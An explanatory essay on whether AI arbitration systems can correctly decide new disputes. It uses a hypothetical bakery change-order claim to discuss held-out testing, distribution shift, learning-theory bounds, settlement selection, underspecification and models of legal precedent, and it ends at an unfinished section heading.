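# Whether AI arbitrators can apply what they have learned to new disputes

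## What an AI arbitrator is and what counts as a new dispute

Arbitration is a private alternative to going to court. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, which runs an arbitration centre, defines it as a procedure in which the parties agree to submit a dispute to one or more arbitrators, who make a binding decision. The parties often agree to this before a dispute arises, through a clause in their contract, and neither can then withdraw alone. They choose the arbitrator together, or each side chooses one and those two agree on a third. They can also choose which country's law applies. An arbitrator differs from a mediator, who only helps the parties negotiate. WIPO's *Guide to Arbitration* describes arbitration as the adjudication of rights.

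An arbitrator's decision, called an award, is harder to overturn than most court judgments. More than 165 states have joined the New York Convention, the treaty under which national courts enforce international awards. Courts can set an award aside only in very limited circumstances, so a mistaken award will usually stand. Arbitration is also confidential. WIPO's rules require confidentiality for the award, what the parties disclosed during the arbitration, and even the fact that it took place. Outside researchers studying AI in arbitration can therefore rarely obtain awards, and mostly have to experiment on court decisions instead.

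An AI arbitrator is a system that analyses the parties' submissions and proposes or makes the decision, with or without human review. Broyde and Mei (2024) argue in *Don't Kill the Baby! The Case for AI in Arbitration* that the Federal Arbitration Act, the main US statute on arbitration, already lets parties choose such a system by contract. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator is a more cautious version, which drafts an award for a human arbitrator to revise and sign. In either case, the proposed outcome comes from a decision pattern, which is the relation between facts, arguments and outcomes that a model has picked up from past decisions or written rules. That pattern may not give correct answers when a dispute differs from the ones it was based on.

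### The builder's claim

Suppose the owner of a bakery in New Hampshire hires a builder to fit out the shop for a fixed $200,000. Under the contract, the builder gets paid for extra work only if both sides sign a written change order, with a price, before the work starts. Disputes go to arbitration under New Hampshire law. In the second month, the owner asks for an extra window. The builder puts it in and bills $3,000, and the owner pays, though nobody has signed anything. In the fourth month, the owner asks by text message for a finished storeroom. The builder finishes it and bills $18,000. The owner refuses to pay because there is no signed change order and the builder never mentioned a price. The builder answers that the owner asked for the storeroom, watched the work go on, and had paid for the window without a signed change order.

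The bakery is invented, but its facts follow a real case, *RJH Builders v. Thistle*, which the American Society of Civil Engineers recounts in *Contractors can prevail if conduct overrides strict change order requirements* (2026). A couple building a $510,000 house asked for changes informally, paid for a first batch of extras they hadn't signed for in August 2019, and refused to pay the next invoice that November. Under their contract, a party could waive a term only in a signed document. The New Hampshire Supreme Court still upheld judgment for the builder in 2026, because both sides had waived the change order procedure by repeatedly ignoring it.

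Researchers on legal reasoning use the term "factors" for typical facts that favour one side, such as the missing signature (for the owner) or the earlier payment (for the builder). Much of what follows depends on how a system handles them.

### Where the decision pattern comes from

Much published research uses a classifier, a model that reads a description of a case and assigns it one of a few labels. Developers train it on many past cases with known outcomes, adjusting it until its labels match those outcomes. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), for example, gave models the facts and claims of UK Employment Tribunal cases and asked for one of four answers: the claimant wins, loses, partly wins, or "other". For the bakery, a classifier would return something like "claimant wins", without reasons or a sum of money. A case is new to a classifier if it was not among the training examples, which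 the developers can check against a list.

Developers can also start from a language model, a model trained on large amounts of general text that can read submissions and write answers. They train it further on past awards so that it drafts awards with reasons. With this approach, it is harder to establish that a case is new. The developers know which awards they used, but the general text may include the dispute itself or one much like it. Confidentiality should keep most awards out of that text, but not court decisions on the same kind of clause or lawyers' articles about those decisions.

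Developers can also leave a general language model as it is and put the rules and precedents into its instructions, the text it receives together with the parties' submissions. Almost any dispute will be absent from the instructions, so a more useful test of whether it is new is whether the supplied rules and precedents cover it and whether the model could have learned the answer in its original training. When the law changes, developers need to change only the instructions, but the wording of those instructions can affect how well the model performs. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) cites work from 2021 in which reordering the examples in a prompt changed performance by double-digit percentage points, though newer models may be less sensitive to order.

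These methods can be combined. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* describes the American Arbitration Association's system as using both training on past construction awards and structured prompts.

### Memorising, shortcuts and the rationale

Generalisation means correctly deciding cases that the model did not learn from. Developers usually check for it with a held-out test, in which they keep some cases back from training and compare the model's answers on them with the recorded outcomes. A good score is encouraging, but a model can reach one without learning anything that an arbitrator would recognise as a reason for a decision.

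The crudest way for a model to pass a test is to memorise the answers, which it can do if the test cases have leaked into its training text. Kapoor and colleagues cite a check of OpenAI's 2023 model, GPT-4, on easy problems from a programming contest site. It solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. GPT-4 is out of date, but developers can still make the mistake of testing its successors on cases from their training text. Kapoor and colleagues add that memorisation comes in degrees, since even when a given problem is not in the training text, something close to it probably is.

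A model can also copy a surface regularity, a feature that happened to accompany the outcome in past cases but does not justify it. In a second New Hampshire dispute, *Kinetic Systems, Inc. v. IPS-Integrated Project Services, LLC* (2024), a subcontractor on a commercial project sought nearly $14 million for extra work. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire enforced the change order procedure and rejected the untimely claims. A model that had learned only from *RJH Builders* and *Kinetic Systems* could conclude that builders win against homeowners and lose against companies, or that small claims succeed and large ones fail, because either rule fits both outcomes.

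The rationale, meaning the rule or reasons that justify a decision, is different. As the law firm's comparison in Bernstein Shur's *Contractors Must Consistently Enforce Change-Order Requirements to Avoid Waiver of Procedural Protections* explains, what mattered was whether the parties had behaved as though the procedure was optional. The couple in *RJH Builders* had. The general contractor in *Kinetic Systems* had rejected late claims and relied on the contract's wording. It had also paid some amounts after the work was finished, and the court treated those payments as part of settling disputes under the contract, so even "the other side paid for earlier extras" is not a safe rule by itself. On the bakery claim the patterns come apart. A model that goes by the type of customer would side with the owner, because a bakery is a business, while the rationale of *RJH Builders* favours the builder.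 (The shortcut is not entirely foolish: Bernstein Shur notes that courts are more likely to hold sophisticated commercial parties to their procedures. That makes it harder to catch.)

A real training set has far more than two cases, so the silliest shortcuts would presumably disappear, but subtler ones can go undetected even when a model is tested on cases held out of training. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, point out that most systems learn from the "facts" section of published judgments, which judges write to fit the decision. They cite an experiment on the European Court of Human Rights in which the best model's F1 score, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses, was 0.92 out of 1 on facts from final judgments but only 0.64 on facts the court had published before deciding. Some of that drop may be because the earlier documents contained less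 information. But a held-out test on final judgments could not have revealed the problem, because the held-out cases contained the same hints about the outcome as the training cases.

Held-out cases also normally come from the same collection as the training cases, but a system in use may receive a different mix of cases, a problem called distribution shift. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developers trained it on 1.5 million cases from across the country, but in Cook County, Illinois, the rate of violent reoffending was ten times lower than in those data, and the tool's estimates there were badly wrong. An AI arbitrator that had learned from disputes over factories could go wrong in a similar way if it then received a stream of claims about bakeries.

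### Five kinds of new dispute

Whether a system works on new cases depends heavily on what is new about them. Variations on the bakery dispute illustrate five kinds of novelty.

The mildest kind of new dispute has new facts of a familiar type. For example, the owner asks for a skylight instead of a storeroom, by voicemail instead of text, and the bill is $11,000. None of these differences matters legally. A held-out test drawn at random from one institution's awards probably consists mostly of such cases, so a good score on it is mainly evidence of how well the AI handles this kind of dispute.

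A new dispute can also combine familiar factors in a new way. Suppose the owner paid for the window but wrote in the same email that any further extra would need a signed order. The informal request and the earlier payment resemble *RJH Builders*, while the insistence on procedure resembles *Kinetic Systems*. An arbitrator has seen each factor before, but neither decision establishes how to weigh them against each other. Such cases should be common, because ten factors, each either present or absent, allow 1,024 combinations, and a collection of awards about one clause will have no examples of many of them.

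A new industry, contract form or legal system changes the rules as well as the facts. Equipment World's *Court focuses on lack of a written Change Order* quotes the standard American form AIA A201, which requires the architect to sign a change order as well as the owner and the contractor. ASCE explains that if the customer is the federal government, the builder can argue that missing paperwork did no harm, and the government must then show that it did. Many states take a similar view, while others hold the parties strictly to the contract unless their conduct makes that inappropriate.

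In London the builder would face a different rule again. In *Rock Advertising Limited v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that a spoken agreement to reschedule payments under an office licence was invalid because the licence allowed changes only in signed writing. The safeguard is estoppel, which can stop a party from going back on what it led the other to rely on. It requires words or conduct that unequivocally represent the informal change as valid, plus something more than the informal promise itself. The London builder could point to the payment for the window, but the argument would be harder to win than in New Hampshire. A model trained on New Hampshire outcomes would have no basis for accounting for that difference.

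A change in the law can reverse an outcome even when the facts and the place stay the same. Machine-learning researchers call this concept drift. In *Rock Advertising*, the Court of Appeal held in 2016 that the spoken agreement was binding, but the Supreme Court overturned that ruling two years later. A model trained on English decisions from the years between would have learned the rule that the Supreme Court later rejected. Medvedeva, Ustun and colleagues observed a drop in performance and suggest that changes in how courts interpret the law may be one cause.

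A newer example is a California act covering private construction contracts made from January 1, 2026 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 440*, 2025). It gives the owner 30 days to answer a builder's formal claim and adds interest of 2 percent a month to sums that turn out to be owed. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) interprets the act as able to override contractual requirements for approving change orders. The act still allows reasonable change order procedures that do not conflict with its own, so it is not yet clear how much a missing signature will matter, and awards under older contracts cannot settle the question. The act would cover a bakery in a commercial building but not a house like the one in *RJH Builders*. It expires in 2030, when a model trained on awards under it would in turn be out of date.

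The remaining kind is a question that no rule or past decision settles. Suppose the London owner admits owing £18,000 but is short of money, and the builder agrees in a signed letter to accept £12,000, then claims the rest after all. English law generally enforces a promise only if the other side gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. Abbott (2018), in *Case Comment*, describes conflicting authorities on whether a better chance of getting paid at all counts. The Court of Appeal in *Rock Advertising* had accepted such practical benefits as enough. The Supreme Court declined to rule on the issue because it could decide the appeal without doing so, but remarked that it was "probably ripe for re-examination". An arbitrator whose award depended on the answer would have to choose one and defend it, and a tester would have no agreed outcome to score that choice against.

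### Predicting an award and deciding a dispute

An AI arbitrator's answer might count as correct because it matches what a human arbitrator would have decided, or because the law and the evidence support it. A held-out test measures how well the AI's answers match recorded decisions. The two standards will mostly agree on new facts of a familiar type. They diverge when the human decision is doubtful, as in *Rock Advertising*, where the first judge found for the landlord, the Court of Appeal for the tenant and the Supreme Court for the landlord again. An AI that correctly predicted the Court of Appeal's ruling would have met the first standard but misstated the law.

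Several researchers who work on these systems stress that predicting a decision is different from making one. Medvedeva, Ustun and colleagues say their own models guess from patterns of words, which they call a very different task from deciding. Bex and Prakken, in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, conclude that a predictor can help a judge in an individual case only if it gives legal justifications, and that only those justifications should then matter. Medvedeva and McBride reject any use of predictors for judicial decisions. They also found that only 12 of the 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions used data suited to the task. A language model that writes out its reasons looks more like a judge than a classifier does, but its reasons can be plausible even if they did not produce the outcome.

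This work is about courts. The gap between the standards is probably harder to close in arbitration, because appeals correct some judicial errors and leave a public record of the correction, whereas a mistaken award usually stands. The mistaken award then has the same status in the training data as a sound one, and a model that imitated arbitrators perfectly would also imitate their mistakes.

One reply to this appeals to consent. Broyde and Mei stress that arbitration lets parties define their own standards of fairness, and two parties arguing over an $18,000 storeroom might reasonably accept a cheap and accurate forecast of what a typical arbitrator would award. That makes sense as long as typical arbitrators would broadly agree. They might well disagree about the London builder's £12,000 letter, and the system would then have little to forecast.

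## What learning theory promises about new cases

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how well a model's results on some cases predict its results on others. It gives fairly exact answers about how reliably a test on held-out cases predicts results on new ones, and under which conditions. It assumes the outcomes in the data are correct, so it cannot show whether past arbitrators decided well.

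Suppose an arbitration institution trains a classifier on its change order awards, holding back 150 for testing. The classifier gets 18 of those wrong, so its test error is 12%. The institution wants to know the true error, which is the probability of a wrong answer on a case drawn at random from the same population as the awards. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, compares the true error to the average height of a large population, which can only be estimated from a sample.

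An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far apart the two errors are likely to be. With n test cases, the true error lies within

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the test error with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence δ is 0.05, so ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. Dividing by 300 and taking the square root gives 0.11, or 11 percentage points. The classifier's true error could therefore be anywhere from about 1% to 23%.

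Larger tests narrow the margin slowly, because it shrinks only with the square root of the number of awards. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of 5 points takes about 740 awards and a margin of 1 point about 18,400, which is probably more than any institution has on one type of clause. The inequality is conservative because it holds for every possible true error rate. For a classifier with 12% error tested on 150 awards, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 5 points. Even with that narrower margin, 150 awards are enough to distinguish a good system from a bad one, but too few to distinguish it from a slightly better one.

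The calculation also depends on how the developers run the test. MLweb's *My first error bound (and why it is useless)*, from an online course, stresses that the inequality holds only for a classifier fixed in advance. If the developers try 20 finished versions on the same 150 awards and keep the best, a margin that covers all 20 at once is about 15 points. If they design each version after seeing the last one's score, even that margin no longer holds, because the test cases have influenced the design. The cases must also be independent. Thirty awards from one housing development, with the same contractor and the same arbitrator, provide less evidence than thirty unrelated ones.

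The margin also applies to the average error across disputes, so a classifier with 12% error might be wrong on nearly every dispute like the bakery's and right on almost all the others.

### Three ways for new disputes to differ

The guarantee assumes that future disputes come from the same source as the test cases, so it no longer holds under distribution shift. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper about software that tracks what students know, concisely defines the possible changes. Here, X stands for the facts and arguments, Y for the outcome, and P for the probability of each.

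In covariate shift, the distribution of facts, P(X), changes, but the probability of each outcome given those facts, P(Y|X), stays the same. An institution that used to hear from hotel developers might start to hear from bakeries and hair salons, whose owners order extras by text message. New Hampshire's rule on waiver has not changed, but the classifier now receives facts that were rare in its training data.

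In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Suppose the institution halves its filing fee and builders then bring more weak claims. The builders' success rate drops from 60% to 40%, but their successful claims still look like earlier successful claims, and their failed claims like earlier failed ones.

In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same facts should receive a different outcome. This happens when a classifier trained on New Hampshire cases is given a dispute governed by English law. Concept drift is concept shift that happens over time.

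Developers can partly correct for covariate shift by reweighting past awards. If text-message extras make up 10% of past awards but 50% of new disputes, each past award of that type should count five times, and each of the others about 0.56 times. Calculating these weights requires the new submissions but not their outcomes. The method fails when a type of dispute never occurred in the past, because there are no awards of that type to reweight.

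Concept shift is harder. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives a hypothetical example in which all cats become "dogs" overnight and all dogs "cats", while the pictures stay the same. Nobody could detect this from the pictures alone. Similarly, the submissions an arbitrator receives the week after a supreme court reverses a rule may look just like those from the week before. Courts and legislatures publish their changes to the law, so a lawyer can tell the developers about them, but nobody announces a gradual change in how arbitrators apply an unchanged rule.

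### A bound on error in unfamiliar disputes

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known limit on how much worse a model can do in a new setting. It applies to models that choose between two answers, such as "the claim succeeds" and "the claim fails". Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

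The source is the collection of past disputes, and the target is the stream of new ones. The source error is the model's true error on disputes like the past ones, and a held-out test gives an estimate of it.

The divergence measures how different the two streams are for the family of models that the developers are choosing from. Take any two models in the family and compare how often they disagree on old disputes and on new ones. Half the divergence is the largest such gap. If two models disagree on 2% of old disputes and 30% of new ones, this term is at least 28 points. Developers can estimate it without knowing any outcomes, in practice by training another model to tell old submissions from new. The more easily it can do so, the larger the divergence. (Such a detector could also trigger referral to a human.)

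The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on old and new disputes that any one model in the family can achieve. It is small only if a single decision pattern works in both settings.

The proof considers two cases. When the trained model errs on a new dispute, either the compromise model errs too or the two models disagree. Their rate of disagreement on new disputes exceeds their rate on old ones by at most half the divergence. On old disputes they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates. The trained model's error rate on new disputes is therefore at most the source error plus half the divergence plus λ, the sum of the compromise model's error rates in the two settings. With invented values of 5% for the source error, 10% for half the divergence and 4% for λ, the error on new disputes is at most 19%, and it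 may well be lower.

Suppose that a New Hampshire institution and a London one receive identical streams of disputes, described without mention of the governing law. The divergence between the streams is zero, but in 30% of the disputes the builder should win in New Hampshire and lose in London. A model gives the same answer to identical descriptions, so it is wrong in one of the two places on each of those disputes, and λ is at least 30%. A model that is perfect in New Hampshire has a 30% error in London. If every dispute should be decided the opposite way in London, λ is 100%, and the bound guarantees only that the error will not exceed 100%, which is true of any model. Ben-David and colleagues accept that there is no hope of learning a good model from the source alone when λ is large. They expected the correct answers to differ little between settings, which is reasonable for their example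 of a spam filter moving to a new user, but not for two legal systems.

Developers also can't measure λ in advance. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), measuring it usually takes at least some correct answers from the new setting. Before the London institution has decided any cases, developers would have no such answers, and the comparison of submissions would look perfect.

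Stating the governing law in every description could reduce λ to nearly zero, because one model could then be right in both places. But old and new descriptions would no longer overlap. Two models could agree on every New Hampshire dispute and disagree on every London one, so the divergence term could rise to 100%. The bound would be as uninformative as before, and the developers still wouldn't know what to do with English disputes.

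Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, found a related flaw in later bounds that include a separate term for concept shift. That term has no definite value where old and new cases don't overlap, because the old data don't determine the outcome of cases they never contained. Their replacement pairs new cases with similar old ones and compares the outcomes, so the shift can be estimated from samples. It works best for models whose answers change gradually as the input changes. In a contract dispute, a single signature can reverse the result, so the method may give only loose bounds for awards. They tested it on enzyme data and images.

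### Why the mix of disputes moves

An AI arbitrator's overall error rate can rise a lot when more of its disputes are unfamiliar, even if the model and the law stay the same. Suppose, using invented figures, that it errs on 3% of familiar disputes and 30% of unfamiliar ones. If 90% of its disputes are familiar, its overall error rate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 30% = 5.7%. If only half are familiar, the rate is 16.5%.

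A held-out test at the 90/10 mix would give little warning of this. Only about 15 of 150 awards would be unfamiliar, and Hoeffding's margin for 15 cases is 35 points. The developers would have to collect unfamiliar disputes on purpose and report the errors on them separately.

The mix of disputes could change for many reasons, including a recession or a new type of customer, but two come from the parties' own choices. The first is settlement. Priest and Klein (1984) argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* that the disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes. Their model places each dispute on a line according to how far the defendant departed from the legal standard. Both sides know the standard, but each independently misjudges where their dispute lies on the line. They go to trial if the claimant's estimate of the claimant's chance of winning exceeds the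 defendant's estimate of that chance by more than a threshold, which is the extra cost of going to trial instead of settling, divided by the sum at stake.

Clear cases tend to stay out of court because the parties largely agree on who would win. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) compares two disputes in which the parties' readings of the facts differ by the same amount. When the facts are close to the legal standard, the claimant estimates a 50% chance of winning the case and the defendant puts the claimant's chance at 16%, a gap of 34 points. When the facts are far from the standard, the estimates are 2.2% and 0.1%, a gap of about 2 points.

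For the $18,000 storeroom, if arbitrating costs the two sides together $4,000 more than settling, the threshold is 22 points, so the close dispute goes to arbitration and the lopsided one settles. Past awards would then contain too many close calls and too few clear cases. But if an AI arbitrator brings the extra cost down to $300, the threshold falls below 2 points and the lopsided dispute goes to arbitration too. The lower cost would therefore bring the AI a mix of disputes unlike the one in its training data. Clear cases are presumably easier, so this shift might even lower the error rate. But parties who can forecast the AI's decisions accurately will settle more often, leaving it with the closest disputes.

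Later research has supported the general idea more than the details. Priest and Klein also predicted that, under certain conditions, claimants would win about half of all trials. Klerman and Lee report that most other models don't support this and that the evidence for it is modest. Priest and Klein had assumed that nearly all US cases settle, but a better estimate is around two-thirds. Outside the United States, the rate is often 20% or lower. Newer models also account for cases where one side knows more than the other. If a contractor knows its claim is bad and the owner doesn't, the disputes that remain after others settle may be one-sided rather than close.

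Some of the best evidence for selection comes from Studdert and Mello's study of US medical malpractice claims, which Klerman and Lee describe. Experts reviewed the files of settled and tried claims. Only 10% of the claims that involved a medical error were resolved by trial, compared with 23% of those that didn't. Siegelman and Donohue (1995), in *The Selection of Employment Discrimination Disputes for Litigation*, found that claimants who filed during recessions settled more often and won less often, so the mix of cases can change with the economy. By contrast, Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, found that settlements and court awards in New York had remarkably similar distributions. This may mean there was little selection, but they show that models with selection can fit the same data.

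This evidence all comes from courts. Parties to an arbitration also settle, so the disputes that reach an award seem likely to be a selected sample too. But the direction and size of that selection could differ by type of dispute, so an institution can't simply apply a correction estimated from court data.

The second choice is to adapt to a known decision-maker. In an example from *Dive into Deep Learning*, a lender notices that applicants in Oxford shoes repay more often than applicants in sneakers, and starts to favour them. Soon every applicant wears Oxfords, but nobody has become more creditworthy. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt and colleagues, 2015) treats this as a game in which a "Jury" commits to a classifier and a "Contestant" then alters its features, at some cost, to get a better result. The paper proves that computing a nearly optimal classifier for the Jury is intractable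 in general, although some cost structures are easier. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this intractability result to classifiers that are optimal only among their close neighbours. These worst-case results don't rule out a decent defence in a particular setting, but developers shouldn't expect one that works in general.

In the bakery's case, an owner who hears that earlier payments count as waiver could print "paid without waiving the change order procedure" on every transfer but go on ordering extras by text. The phrase would then change little about how the parties behave, and an AI arbitrator that gave it great weight because careful owners used to write it would be wrong more often. The owner might instead start insisting on signed orders, which is what contract law is meant to encourage. An AI arbitrator could tell these two responses apart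 if it had learned the rationale for the waiver rule rather than just the phrase.

Confidential awards should slow this adaptation. They also make it uneven, because a contractor with forty disputes before the same system can learn how it tends to rule, unlike a bakery with only one.

When the mix of cases changes over time, the usual response is to retrain on recent ones. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when predictions influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. They define a model as performatively stable if it fits the data that result from its own use, and give conditions under which repeated retraining leads to such a model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of algorithms that learn continuously converges to stability.

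However, stability is a weak assurance for an arbitrator. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish learning, in which a model comes to fit the world, from steering, in which the model changes the world to match its predictions. If an institution retrains its AI arbitrator on awards that the AI drafted, the outcomes treated as correct are largely the AI's own. Its measured error could then approach zero even if it repeated the same mistake for years.

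### Equal scores, different awards

Training on the same data could produce any of several different AI arbitrators. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out cases. They retrained models for medical imaging, language processing and other tasks, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. The versions did equally well on held-out cases but differed on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. The data had too little information to single out the right pattern, so the pattern each version learned depended on those arbitrary choices. If the only problem had been a biased collection of cases, every version should have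 shown the same defect.

A test can fail to reveal this. Wherever two models disagree, at least one is wrong, so two models with 3% error on familiar disputes can disagree on at most 6% of them. But they can disagree on every dispute of a kind absent from the test. One might decide based on whether the customer is a business, and the other based on whether the parties had ignored the procedure. The institution would see equal scores, even though the decision about the bakery's $18,000 would depend on the random seed used in training.

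It isn't known how often this would happen with awards, but results from other fields are not reassuring. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes having many equally accurate models as prevalent in noisy tasks such as predicting reoffending. Arbitration is probably noisy too, because arbitrators differ. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) measured ambiguity, roughly the share of cases on which models of similar accuracy give conflicting answers. It reached about 50% on one dataset but was typically below 20% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Large language models have a version of the problem too. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained from different seeds agree more reliably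 on frequent words than on rare ones.

Developers can test for underspecification by changing one fact at a time. If they turn the bakery into a private house but keep the parties' conduct the same, the change should matter little. If they remove the earlier payment for the window, the builder's case should get weaker. A 1993 experiment looked for the same kind of hidden error using invented welfare-benefit claims and known rules. Developers can also train several versions and send a dispute to a human when the versions disagree, although versions that share a shortcut will agree on the wrong answer.

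### Supplying the rule in the instructions

A general language model can instead receive the law in its instructions. The London institution can give it the rule from *Rock Advertising* and the New Hampshire institution the rule from *RJH Builders*, so the model can treat the same facts differently. Concept shift then becomes a change in the input. Hoeffding's inequality still applies to a held-out test of the whole system, but rewriting the instructions creates a new system that needs a new test. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues is of little use here, because nobody can describe the model's "source", a large part of the internet, precisely enough to compare it with a stream of disputes.

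How well models apply what they have just read remains an empirical question. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information either in the prompt or through further training. Overall, the models generalised more flexibly from the prompt. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, tested 18 open models on artificial languages, whose grammar the researchers control completely. Here, however, further training generally worked better than prompting on new strings from the same language. On different languages the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only when the new language was close to the one they had learned.

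The two findings are compatible. Ghosh and colleagues gave the models only examples, so the models had to infer the grammar. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their experiment is more like giving an AI arbitrator a prompt full of past awards than giving it one that states the rule.

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested stated rules more directly. Experts wrote 500 sets of materials containing knowledge that the models could not have already learned. One set gave the complete legal system of a fictional country, with precedents, and the model had to decide cases under it. The ten models tested solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Those models are now well behind the best available. Each task also had about 17 marking criteria on average, so a model could fail a task without deciding a case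 wrongly. The types of error are more informative than the scores. Many failures came from ignoring the supplied material. The models also did worse when they had to infer a law from data than when the materials stated the rules, which is a reason to give an AI arbitrator the rationale as well as past awards.

Better prompting may not fix this easily. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve existing methods on the same benchmark and found limited gains over giving the model the full text. Missing information was rarely the obstacle, since 95.5% of the requirements it examined could be traced to the task or the supplied material. The danger for the London builder is that a model trained on far more text about American waiver than about English estoppel will apply American waiver even when the English rules are in the material it was given.

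Supplying the rule also doesn't fill gaps in the rule. An instruction that parties "may waive the procedure by repeatedly ignoring it" doesn't establish whether one earlier payment is enough. Running the AI arbitrator ten times and looking for disagreement may not reveal such a gap, and ten identical awards for the builder would be poor evidence that the law on a single payment is settled. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) ran a similar test with programming tasks that lacked necessary details. On one benchmark, between 50.3% and 73.0% of the incomplete tasks, depending on the model and the version of the tasks, produced ten programs that behaved indistinguishably. For those tasks, the repeated runs gave no sign that another reading existed.

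## When past decisions settle a new dispute and when they do not

To mark an AI arbitrator's answer right or wrong, a tester needs to know whether past decisions settle the new dispute and, if so, how. Legal theorists were arguing about these questions long before anyone trained a model on arbitration awards, and some have made their theories precise enough to calculate with.

### Why past awards fit many rules

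In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart describes a father who takes off his hat on entering a church and expects his son to learn by watching. The boy can't tell from the example alone whether he has to use the same hand, move just as slowly or put the hat under the seat. He works it out because he has common sense and knows roughly what adults care about.

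Without that kind of knowledge, examples settle very little. Ten factors allow 1,024 possible disputes, and a rule, in the loosest sense, is any assignment of a winner to each of them. An institution with 200 awards, no two with the same factors, knows 200 of the winners. Either side could win each of the other 824 disputes, so 2^824 rules (a number with 249 digits) agree with every award. On any dispute outside the 200, exactly half of those rules favour the builder and half favour the owner.

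Most of these rules are absurd. One, for example, follows the awards in the 200 known disputes and decides the rest by whether the number of factors is odd. It fits the awards perfectly, so a developer or lawyer has to reject it on other grounds. They can eliminate a great many such rules with the modest assumption that an extra fact in the builder's favour should never turn a win for the builder into a loss.

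### The result model and the reason model

The philosopher John Horty introduced two models of precedent that build on this idea. Mullins (2026) sets out both in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*. Each model describes a case by its factors and its outcome.

In the result model, a past win for the builder forces another one if the new dispute is at least as strong for the builder. Write B for the set of factors that favour the builder and O for the set that favour the owner. The new dispute is at least as strong if

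B(old) ⊆ B(new) and O(new) ⊆ O(old),

where ⊆ means "is a subset of". In other words, the builder has everything that the earlier builder had, and the owner has nothing that the earlier owner lacked. Lawyers call this *a fortiori* reasoning.

The reason model also takes account of the reason that the earlier court gave, R, which consists of some or all of the winner's factors. By its decision, the court gave R priority over all the owner's factors in that case, singly or together, and later decisions must not reverse this priority. When R is present again, a tribunal can find for the owner only by relying on at least one owner factor that was absent from the earlier case. If there is none, the builder has to win. The condition is therefore

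R ⊆ B(new) and O(new) ⊆ O(old).

R is often smaller than B(old), so the reason model can settle more disputes.

Suppose the only precedent in the bakery's state is a case about a restaurant. Nobody had signed an order for the extra work, which favoured the owner. But the owner had accepted the finished work and had known that it would cost extra, both of which favoured the builder. The court found for the builder because the owner had accepted the work.

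The bakery's owner accepted the storeroom by moving sacks of flour into it, but honestly believed that the $200,000 covered it, since the builder never mentioned a price. (The earlier payment for the window also favors the builder, but leaving it out doesn't change any of the results for this precedent.) The result model leaves the dispute open because the bakery's builder lacks one of the restaurant builder's strengths, the owner's knowledge. In the reason model the builder wins, because acceptance outweighed the missing signature in the restaurant case, and the missing signature is the only factor that favors the bakery's owner.

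Suppose the contract also required the builder to give notice of any claim within 21 days, and the builder waited two months. Neither model forces an outcome, because the owner now has a factor that the restaurant's owner lacked. The reason model still restricts how an arbitrator can justify a win for the owner. Such an award is consistent with the precedent if it relies on the late notice but contradicts it if it relies on the missing signature alone, and a tester who compared only outcomes would accept it either way.

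| New dispute | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| Same factors as the restaurant case | Builder wins | Builder wins |
| Owner did not know about the extra cost | Open | Builder wins |
| Builder also gave late notice | Open | Open |
| Owner never accepted the work | Open | Open |

With ten factors, five favoring each side, the restaurant precedent would settle 16 of the 1,024 possible disputes under the result model and 32 under the reason model. A precedent settles more disputes when more factors favored the losing side. If the restaurant's builder had won for the same reason despite all five of the owner's factors, the precedent would settle 512 disputes under the reason model. Some combinations of factors are more common than others in real disputes, so a precedent may settle a much larger share of actual claims than these counts suggest.

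The choice of a model of precedent affects what training data an AI arbitrator needs. A classifier trained on facts and outcomes has the information the result model uses but lacks the reasons, so it cannot distinguish a restaurant case decided on acceptance from one decided on knowledge. A language model trained on full decisions at least has access to the reasons.

### Disagreements about distinguishing

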